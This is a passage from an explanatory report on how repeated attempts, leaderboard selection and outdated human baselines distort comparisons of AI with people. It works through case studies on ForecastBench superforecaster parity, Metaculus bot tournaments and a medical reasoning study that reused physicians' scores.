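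More attempts don't help much when the method for choosing among the answers is poor. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and on 98.44% with 10,000. But when they used majority vote or another model's ratings to choose one answer per problem, the best score rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

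A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits the score, however many attempts the system gets. For example, the earlier system that succeeds 30% of the time might keep trying until an answer passes a check that accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. Out of every 100 attempts, 30 would be right and pass, and 7 would be wrong but still pass, so the accepted answer would be right 30/37 of the time, or 81%. On a task where the system succeeds only 2% of the time, the accepted answer would be right 17% of the time.

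Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They used its original tests to decide which programs to accept, then graded the accepted programs with a much more thorough set. Weaker models were more likely to produce flawed programs that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) also points out that a checker that makes few mistakes can still add little if it rarely changes which answer the system submits.

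### A better output or a luckier score

Repeated attempts can raise a score by producing a better output or just by giving more chances for a lucky result, and the two can look the same in a table of results. A programmer might ask a model for ten programs, run the tests that came with the job and keep one that passes. The extra attempts take computing time, but they are a real gain in capability because the programmer ends up with a better program. If a tester runs a model ten times and publishes the highest score, the model is no better than before. The added points are bias and would disappear if the tester ran the model again.

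Readers can tell the two apart by checking whether someone could have made the choice before seeing the true score, and whether the gain would appear again on new questions. Nemotron's choice among its own attempts meets both conditions, while the invented model's best paper meets neither.

Majority voting and averaging are easier to place with the invented model's five runs in more detail. Suppose it always answers 65 of the 100 questions correctly, always gets 25 wrong, and has an even chance on the other ten, where it gives either the right answer or one particular wrong one. That produces the average of 70% and the standard error of 0.7 points. The same five runs can then yield four different headline figures:

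| How someone scores the five runs | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five marks | 70% |
| Majority vote on each question | 70% |
| Best whole paper, chosen by true score | 72% |
| Any right answer among the five counts | 75% |

Averaging the marks gives the AI no advantage, because the average estimates how well one attempt does, only more precisely than a single run could. Taking the best whole paper adds nearly two points through luck. Counting a question as correct if any attempt got it right credits the model with answers that it produced but could not identify as correct, so 75% is the most that even a perfect selector could get from these runs.

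Majority voting needs no answer key, so any improvement it brings is real. It doesn't help here because the model is evenly split on the ten uncertain questions. If the model were right 60% of the time on a question, a vote of five would be right 68% of the time. If it were right only 40% of the time, the vote would lower that to 32%. As the number of votes grows, the result for each question settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, so the accuracy of voting approaches a fixed limit, as *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves.

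Averaging answers is different from averaging marks. If a model makes five numerical forecasts and submits their mean, the mean will usually be more accurate than a typical single forecast. This is also a real improvement, but the result applies to a system that makes five forecasts per question, and the claim should include that detail.

### Leaderboards as hidden attempts

Extra attempts can also come from many different systems. Suppose 20 systems are each exactly as good as the human baseline, and a tester checks whether each one beats it, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one system passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and the headline will be about a system that passed even though it is no better than the baseline.

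The tests are rarely independent, though, because every system is compared with the same human score. If that score is as uncertain as each system's own, the chance of at least one false success falls to about 34%. But the false successes then tend to come in groups, because if the people in the sample happened to do badly, several systems will pass together and seem to confirm one another. Twenty systems is also a small number for a public leaderboard. The forecasting test ForecastBench, for example, has 527 entries.

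Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even when every entrant is honest and submits once. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect, known as the winner's curse, by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and had 173 entries at the time, two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

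The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues also checked their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error in the top model's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Inflation could account for an AI's two-point lead over people, but it would matter little to a 20-point lead.

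Some entrants also make many attempts in private. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, let companies test unreleased models on its users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they did not release. Arena ranks AI systems against one another, not against people, but publishing only the best of many private scores would raise an AI's score in the same way in a comparison with people.

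To see how much a score could vary by luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulation of the gain from private testing is less convincing, because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

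In its response|, Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this.

Arena said that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the effect fades as new votes come in. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead gives a 51.6% chance of winning a match, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. Arena also pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise.

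The difference between the copies' scores is probably noise, and a company gains from noise when it picks the top score. The copies' scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical entries would typically score about 20 points, or two standard errors, too high. Arena's lower figure may reflect more votes per entry. New votes remove the bias gradually. If the old votes stay in the total and an equal number of new ones arrive, half of the bias remains.

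Arena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. This is right to the extent that the variants differ in quality. If true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. A company can fairly use the test to choose a variant, but it needs new votes to find out how good that variant is.

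Arena had already changed its rules once that spring. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human judges. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that Arena had not addressed the paper's point, which was that a company can still look at all of its private scores and then release the highest-scoring model. Arena later promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

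Outsiders usually can't see how many variants a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden attempts there could be before a claim no longer holds. That number depends on how similar the variants are, since near-copies give a company little to choose from. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

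The similarity has to be measured on the score that determines the ranking. For one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions in two tests combined, but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The smaller test had 1,319 questions against 14,042, so its score was much noisier, and the variants differed more on it. By the formula above, selection can raise the score more than twice as much at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.90.

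Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically clear even before allowing for hidden attempts. One of the other three leads would no longer be clear if the company had tried as few as three variants of its model.

### When people get the extra attempts

The same arithmetic can put the AI at a disadvantage. If a system is exactly as good as the median person and a tester compares one run of it with the best of ten people, the system will typically appear to be 1.54 standard deviations behind. With the better of two people, the expected gap is 0.56 standard deviations.

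The agent in *AppSci-Bench* scored lower than the better of two people on most tasks, which would often happen even if all three were equally good. On three of the tasks, the agent scored no higher than either person, which is more informative because it doesn't depend on picking the better of the two.

Comparing one AI run with a crowd's median puts the AI at an even greater disadvantage. If 25 people estimate a quantity with independent errors of the same typical size, the errors largely cancel, and the median's typical error is only about a quarter of one person's. An AI as accurate as one of these people would beat the crowd's median only about 16% of the time. People in real crowds tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the crowd's advantage but rarely removes it. An AI can therefore lose to a crowd even if it is better than nearly everyone in it. The tester could instead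 compare the AI with individuals, or compare the median of several AI forecasts with the crowd's.

Readers can correct for this only if they have the individual scores, because a single "human" figure could be the best person's score or the worst person's. Tedeschi and colleagues, who examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, recommend publishing each person's answers so that others can calculate both scores and the gap between them.

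### The case for retries

There is a good case for allowing an AI repeated attempts in a fair test. Each attempt often costs very little, and a user who can check the results has no reason to stop at one. Limiting the AI to a single attempt would then understate what people can get from it.

Brown and colleagues tested models on 300 real software issues and found that five attempts per issue with a cheap model solved more of them, for less money, than one attempt with either of two more expensive models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues in five attempts each, for a total of $10.80. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

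People also revise their work before submitting it. Programmers, for example, run their code, find the bug and try again. Chen and colleagues argue that generating many programs and keeping one that passes the tests approximates this process. If the people in the baseline could revise their work for four hours while the AI could answer only once, the comparison would favour the people.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with people when both can revise their work. It uses past contests in which people write programs for problems such as planning delivery routes. Contestants can resubmit throughout the contest and see a score each time. When AI models could also revise their programs for four hours with feedback, their average performance rose by more than 400 points on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 3,500. In the longer contests, the final ranking uses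 test cases that contestants have not seen. Someone who got lucky on the earlier cases loses that advantage, so the remaining gains mostly reflect real improvement.

Even so, the AI systems revised their programs more times than any person could. The model o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs for a problem, and a specialised agent wrote about 1,000. This advantage is fair when measuring what a system can achieve in four hours, but it would be misleading to conclude that the AI reasons as well as a person with a similar score.

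The way results are combined into one score can also reintroduce selection, by favouring the best attempts. The contests' official rating rewards a contestant's best results and hardly penalises bad ones, partly to encourage people to take risks. o4-mini-high was in the top 11.8% of contestants by that rating, but only in the top 22.3% by average performance. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using the average for AI.

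The defence of retries depends most on how reliably a checker rejects wrong answers. It is strong for formal proofs, because a proof-checking program accepts only valid ones and a thousand failures use up only computing time. It is weaker for ordinary software, because tests miss bugs. Stroebl and colleagues gave models credit for correct programs and a penalty for flawed ones that passed the tests. Even when computing was treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because further attempts added more in penalties than in credit. For a weak model and a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

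The price comparison from Brown and colleagues has a similar weakness. It counted an issue as solved if any of the five programs passed the scoring tests. A company fixing a new bug may not have tests that good until someone writes them, and the cost of writing them should be added to the price of using the cheap model. With weaker tests, the company would have to read the five programs or accept more mistakes.

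Retries are therefore fair when the user will have the same checker as the tester, the checker seldom accepts wrong answers, and the reported cost includes every attempt and the checking. People should also be free to revise their work within the time or money they have. Contest rules that limit or penalise resubmission should apply to both the AI and the people, or whoever reports the comparison should state that they didn't. These conditions can allow a model to write 100 programs and submit the one that passes its own tests, but they rule out having its developers mark five of its exam papers and pick the best.

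## Forecasting and the superforecaster scores of 2024

Several AI systems can now predict events about as well as the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in this comparison were made in July 2024 by *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute has tested AI systems every two weeks since then, and its ForecastBench test had 527 entries by August 2026. The old human baseline, the many attempts, or both could therefore weaken the claim.

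The institute promised to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but it does not seem to have published any results by early December.

### How to score a forecast

The questions on ForecastBench have yes-or-no answers, and forecasters give the probability of a yes. The *Brier score* is the squared error of that probability:

Brier score = (f − o)²,

where f is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't pay on average. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by answering 100%.

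Most people have no idea whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. The ForecastBench leaderboard therefore now shows a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51, so the index is not the percentage of questions that someone got right.

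### The original test

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 200 questions of two types in *ForecastBench*. *Market questions*, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already estimated the probability of the event. *Dataset questions*, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent, come from templates that a program fills in with public data.

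The 39 superforecasters had nine days. Each began by answering 20 random questions alone. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. On average, eight superforecasters answered each question, and their median forecast counted as the group's answer. Another 500 people, representing the general public, each spent about an hour answering 20 questions.

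The human baseline was concurrent, because people and AI models forecast the same 200 questions for the same due date. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, the public's scored 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. If the superforecasters and the model were equally accurate, a gap this large between them would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

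The baseline is now outdated, and this is unusually hard to fix in forecasting. With most tests, researchers can give a new model the same questions that people answered years ago. But the outcomes of many of the 2024 forecasting questions are now public, so a recent model may have learned them in training or could look them up. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the best approach is therefore to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, although that can take months or longer.

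Some researchers have used old questions anyway. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, includes a test on two ForecastBench rounds whose outcomes were already known. The AI scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median was 0.111 (lower is better), but the reviewers don't accept such results as conclusive evidence that any bot equals a superforecaster. In another analysis, covering 177 questions, an AI scored 0.0999 and lost to a human crowd, which scored 0.0952. The AI's score improved to 0.0934, beating the crowd's, after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's.

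### Putting different questions on one scale

Each new round has 500 questions, half of each type, and only AI systems answer them. We can't tell from a raw Brier score in 2026 whether a system is better than the people of 2024, because the 2026 questions may have been easier. The institute estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts the scores for it, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

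For a market question, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score, based on its price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the price implies a 60% chance and the event doesn't happen. The market's error is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% has an error of 0.25, so the adjusted score is

0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11.

A negative score means that the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters' average adjusted score is −0.0173.

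Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own scores. It uses a *two-way fixed-effects model*, which assigns one number to each forecaster and one to each question:

score = forecaster's typical error + question's difficulty + noise.

The model can compare two forecasters who never answered the same question if another forecaster answered some of each one's questions. In an invented example with two rounds, people score 0.10 in the first round and AI model A scores 0.13. In the second, AI model A scores 0.16 and a newer AI model B scores 0.14. Model A did 0.03 worse in the second round, so that round seems to have been 0.03 harder. Model B's score is then equivalent to 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11 in the first round, which is 0.01 worse than the people's score.

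Real comparisons can depend entirely on such chains. GPT-4.5, the top AI model in October 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

The method assumes that model A is as good in the second round as in the first. But a model without access to news may get worse over time, because its knowledge stops at the end of its training. If this caused 0.01 of model A's decline, the second round was only 0.02 harder, and model B is 0.02 behind the people instead of 0.01. Ageing models would therefore make newer ones look better than they are. The institute limits this bias by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, but some could remain.

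The market adjustment needs no chain of models, but it assumes that market prices in 2026 are as accurate as they were in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, beating the market has become harder, and the adjustment would put today's AI at a disadvantage against the people who made forecasts in 2024.

It also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that this assumption is false. When the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Forecasters therefore do better against the market on questions where the market's error is larger, and a group that happened to get more of those questions would have an unfair advantage.

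The superforecasters' mix of questions barely affected their adjusted score. When Dominus reweighted the questions to match the mix in the whole pool, the score improved slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The uncertainty in the score is many times larger than that change, since the score is based on just 57 market questions with known outcomes.

### A human score that moves by itself

On 9 April 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions was 80.3. By 10 August it had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

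Dominus traced the fall to the last step of the calculation. The institute adds a constant to every adjusted score so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score. The constant is the average difficulty of all market questions so far, and it rose by 36.9% over those four months. In April the calculation was

−0.0173 + 0.0561 = 0.0388, which gives an index of 80.3.

In August it was

−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

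The constant is the same for everyone on a given day, so it doesn't change who is ahead, but scores from different days are not comparable. The best AI system scored 75.8 in April and 76.6 in August. If the April system had kept the same record against the market, its August index would have been about 71.8, so the best AI score rose by almost five points on a constant scale. A reader who compared the unadjusted AI and human scores across the two months would think that AI had hardly improved and people had become worse.

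### The evidence for parity

The institute's article lists AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers significant because those questions more often require judgement about unusual events.

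AI reached parity sooner than the institute had expected. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores and projected parity in November 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues updated the projection to May 2027. Both projections had wide margins of error.

Cassi's one-sided p-value is 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values are 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these comes close to showing a difference, but a very small test would also produce high p-values.

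On market questions, Dominus gives Cassi an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Each score therefore has a standard error of about 0.009. Cassi leads by 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012. The data could therefore have missed a difference anywhere in the lead's 95% interval, which runs from Cassi being 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse.

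In the original test, the superforecasters beat the general public by 0.015 on market questions, so the data can't rule out that Cassi trails them by more than the public did. This doesn't make a larger gap likely, but "parity" overstates what such a wide interval shows.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its last human forecasts are from 2024, that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time, and that the results could shift as more questions resolve. It considers parity a better reading of the evidence than AI superiority.

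### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the claim within weeks. The company benefits if people forecast better than AI, but that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score on ForecastBench still dates from July 2024. This is correct, but nobody can calculate the resulting error from ForecastBench alone. Superforecasters may be better in 2026 because they can now use AI, or they may be no better because they were already very experienced in 2024.

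Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can build systems to suit them. The superforecasters had no such preparation, so the comparison favours AI by an unknown amount. This advantage is a weaker explanation for Cassi's result on market questions, because outside platforms write those. However, Good Judgment thinks many market questions resemble dataset questions. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

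#### Copying the market

The leaderboard for the strongest systems gives them the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and some models mostly repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment suspects that the current leaders also get much of their accuracy from market prices.

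Having the price certainly helps. The institute ran its own baseline models with and without it, and Dominus calculates that their median index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time.

But copying alone can't explain Cassi's score. According to Dominus, a system that repeated the price it saw would have scored 70.9 on the index in August, and one that could have used the price from the due date would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Both improved on the price, and the superforecasters could see it too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

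A system could still beat a quiet market without much judgement, for example by looking up the same event on a busier one. Forecasts alone don't show whether Cassi does this. Whether it does may matter little to someone who only wants an accurate probability, but it matters a lot for events that no market covers.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of AI on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability at a little over 90%. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than the market, because a 92% forecast is also good when the event happens.

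#### Eight people against one system

The superforecasters could discuss the questions for roughly the second half of the nine days, so Good Judgment is only partly right that they worked largely alone. The company says teamwork is essential to how they forecast. It also notes that about eight people answered each question, whereas even its basic projects use 16 or more.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results made nearly the opposite complaint, that the institute had compared single AI models with a group's median, which tends to put the AI at a disadvantage.

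A simple model shows how much each complaint could matter. Suppose that forecasters' answers to a question scatter independently around a common value, with a standard deviation of σ. If n of them average their forecasts, the scatter adds about σ²/n to the expected Brier score. With a scatter of 10 percentage points, it adds

- 0.0100 for one forecaster,
- 0.0013 for eight,
- 0.0006 for sixteen.

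Doubling the group from eight to sixteen would have improved the human score by less than 0.001, a negligible amount. Good teamwork could help more than adding people, for instance when one member knows something the others don't.

Moving from one forecaster to eight improves the score by almost 0.009. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was 0.020 behind the superforecasters, so on this assumption nearly half of the gap came from comparing one model with a group. This objection is weaker for Cassi because its system combines several models.

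### Many entries, and one lucky winner

Some respondents to the institute's own survey of experts raised both of the main problems five months before the parity claim. They warned that a frozen 2024 human baseline and multiple AI attempts give AI an advantage that may exaggerate its skill. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes from the survey report of February 2026.

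In March 2026, four entries from Google DeepMind ranked above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By 13 April, more questions had resolved and only one of the four was still above it. Good Judgment attributed the earlier result to noise in a small sample, which is probably right for the three that fell back. The preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions, and an entry can appear there about ten days after submission. Entries appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, which removes some of the early luck.

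By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. These were not 17 independent successes, because three came from one company, Torchcast, and all were measured against the same human score. Even so, chance is a much less convincing explanation for that many, and AI systems probably improved on dataset questions between April and July.

On market questions, Dominus compared each of the 527 entries with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close, each doing significantly better before the correction (p = 0.004 and 0.017, respectively).

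Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair because other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi beforehand. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, but not for Cassi. The institute wrote about Cassi because it had ranked first, and the August analysis includes many of the questions that ranking was based on.

By a rough estimate, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters could be entirely due to selecting the luckiest of several entries. The institute's article mentions five entries that were level with the superforecasters overall or ahead of them on market questions. If all five were equally accurate and their luck was independent, the top scorer would typically look about 1.16 × 0.009 ≈ 0.010 better than it is. Their luck probably overlaps, because they answer many of the same questions. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the figure falls to 0.005,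 about the size of Cassi's lead. The broader finding, that several systems score close to the superforecasters, doesn't depend on picking the luckiest one.

### Testing people every season

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments that avoid the frozen baseline. Its *FutureEval spring results* covers the season from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 of those questions in the same period.

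The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots could answer only in the last 90 minutes of that time and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them, but they could still look up public market prices.

Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and compares the teams with a *head-to-head score*:

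100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 80% and the Pros gave it 90%, the score is −11.8. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and negative scores favour the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
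| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

In spring 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026, the difference was 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that season, and the approximate interval in the table is calculated from it.

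The spring result is better evidence of parity than the summer result, even though the summer score is closer to zero. The whole spring interval lies within five points of zero, so anyone who had decided beforehand that a five-point difference was too small to matter could have claimed parity. The summer interval is too wide to support that claim. Metaculus warns readers not to treat the spring result as a tie.

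These results also made one of Good Judgment's arguments outdated. In July 2026 the company noted that the Pros had won every season by a large margin. This fairly described the earlier seasons, but the margin had almost disappeared in the spring results, which Metaculus published in September.

#### How Metaculus picks the bot team

Metaculus picks the ten bots that it compares with the Pros by ranking bots on questions that the Pros don't answer. In spring 2026, 198 of these questions had usable outcomes. The ten bots with the highest total scores on them formed the team, and only their forecasts on the other 99 questions counted against the Pros. Picking the ten bots with the best results against the Pros would partly have selected the luckiest, whereas good luck in this separate qualifying round gave the team no advantage in the comparison. The procedure is also fair to the bots, because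 Metaculus chooses its Pros by their past results.

This comparison supports claims only about the ten best bots. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the Pros.

The choice of AI matters in other comparisons too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 post that prompted the institute's article, discusses a Metaculus chart on which AI was still far below the Pros in May. The chart covers standard models such as GPT and Claude, without the specialised forecasting software that the best bots use. In the spring tournament, the best bot that Metaculus built around a standard model finished 18th.

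#### Individuals against individuals

Metaculus also ranks people and bots individually, so one forecaster can be compared with one system. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros held six of the top ten places.

The ranking is a little unfair to bots because it uses total scores, so a bot ranks lower when a technical fault makes it miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut was 15th in spring because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score per question would have put it fifth, although the margin of error was large.

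Nearly every Pro beat every bot in a season when the teams were almost level, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had already seen one another's forecasts, so their answers were probably more alike and the median had less scatter to remove. A comparison of teams can therefore show parity even when a comparison of individuals still favours people.

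Bots have done better against less strictly selected opponents. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same questions, and in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with Preseen, a company that enters such bots. The competition was still under way, and a temporary leader among many entrants is likely to have been lucky.

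### How far the parity claim holds

On ForecastBench, the error from many attempts is small enough to estimate. It could plausibly explain Cassi's 0.0047 lead on market questions, but not the general improvement that brought several systems close to the superforecasters. In the Metaculus comparison, choosing the team on separate questions removes the error.

The error from the age of the human scores is harder to estimate. Cassi's lead on market questions would disappear if today's superforecasters beat the market by 0.022 instead of the 0.0173 of 2024. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a little evidence of how they do now. On the day before the US midterm elections, the company's forecasts for 16 races scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, an advantage of 0.015. The Alaska race was still undecided, and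 the opposite result there would have made the advantage 0.022. These figures are consistent with no change since 2024, but the higher one would be enough to eliminate Cassi's lead. They can't settle the question, because the 16 races are related and the company that scored the forecasts also sells them.

The Metaculus results are therefore the best evidence about people in 2026. They support the more modest claim that a team of the best bots now forecasts about as well as a team of ten professionals on questions that resolve within a few months. The institute's claim of parity with superforecasters is plausible, but ForecastBench is not precise enough to establish it, and neither test shows that AI forecasts better than these experts.

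## Medicine and the reuse of physicians' scores from earlier studies

A medical case stays usable longer than a forecasting question because its outcome rarely becomes news. Five of the six experiments in a prominent 2026 study of AI and doctors compared a new model with physicians' scores from earlier studies.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models on diagnosis and *management* (choosing tests and treatments). They reported in *Science* that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, and they described a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Those hundreds all come from earlier studies, and the team tested two physicians itself.

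### Where the physicians' scores came from

An early version of the model, o1-preview, took the first five tests in this table, and o1 took the last.

| Experiment | People in the human baseline | Date of their test | What they could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences, 101 cases | Physicians in an earlier study | Study published in 2025 | Not given in the main article |
| NEJM Healer teaching cases, 20 cases | Attending and resident physicians | Study published in 2024 | Not given in the main article |
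| Grey Matters management cases, 5 cases | 92 physicians | November 2023 to April 2024 | Usual references and the internet; half also had GPT-4 |
| Landmark diagnostic cases, 6 cases | 50 physicians | November to December 2023 | Usual references and the internet; half also had GPT-4 |
| Probability estimates, 5 cases | 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | June 2018 to November 2019 | A paper survey |
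| Emergency-room patients, 76 cases | 2 attending physicians | During the new study | The same records as the model |

Attending physicians have finished their training, while residents are still in it. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call several of the reused scores historical controls.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study with fuller methods, describes blind grading only for the emergency-room experiment. The probability estimates needed no graders, because the researchers compared them with published evidence. In the other four experiments, the graders probably knew they were grading a model.

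The graders also changed. In the trials behind the Grey Matters and Landmark scores, graders marked the physicians' answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A different pair later marked o1-preview's Grey Matters answers, and only one of the original Landmark graders marked its Landmark answers. If the new graders were more generous, the model's scores were inflated relative to the physicians'.

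### The 55-point gap in management

The largest gap is on the Grey Matters cases, where the median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians without AI. The physicians' scores come from a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Each physician had an hour for up to five cases, which raised questions such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance.

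The age of these scores can't plausibly explain the gap. After adjusting for differences between cases and between people, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the AI's lead at 48.4 points, with a 95% interval from 38.3 to 58.5. Physicians would need to have improved by about 38 points for the lead to no longer be statistically significant. In the original trial, even access to GPT-4 raised their scores by only 6.5 points. Physicians who can consult a newer model might improve far more, but their scores would be a baseline for physicians aided by AI.

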